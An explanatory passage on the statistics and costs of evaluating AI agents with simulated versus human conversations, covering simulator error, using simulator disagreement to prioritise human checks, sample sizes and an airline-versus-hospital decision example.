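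Choosing between two agents requires human conversations with both, unless earlier studies have shown that these simulators rank similar agents correctly. Comparing the agents cancels some of the simulators' error, but often not enough. In Zerhoudi's surveys, 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, yet the average error was 19.9 points for single countries and still 16.6 points for differences between two countries.

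Disagreement among simulators can help an evaluator decide which comparisons people should check first. Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons on which the six models disagreed most, as if for human checking. Among comparisons with a clear verdict, the share that missed the human result by more than 10 points fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. Since more than half of those that remained still missed by that much, an evaluator who uses disagreement this way should also have people check some comparisons at random.

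A human comparison costs more when the decision requires more precision. Estimating the difference between two agents to within 0.3 points, with the same standard deviation of 2, takes about 340 human conversations per agent, or about $3,600 in total at the $5.33 that Dou and colleagues paid for a tutoring conversation. If the correlation is 0.8 and the evaluator runs ten further simulated conversations for each human one, she needs only about 140 human conversations per agent. At 9 cents per simulated conversation, the total falls to about $1,800. If the correlation is 0.3, she still needs over 300 per agent, and the simulations cost more than they save.

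Hullman and colleagues therefore ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate a model's error would be just as satisfied using those data alone. For the airline, the answer depends on how close the result is to its standard. If 100 passengers give the agent an average rating of 4.5, it has clearly failed to reach 6, and no correction is needed. At 6.2 with a standard error of 0.20, the result is unclear, and even the weighted correction at a correlation of 0.8 gives an interval that only just excludes 6. An airline could accept that margin if it would lose little by being wrong, but a hospital making the same claim about an agent that advises patients should test it with more patients.
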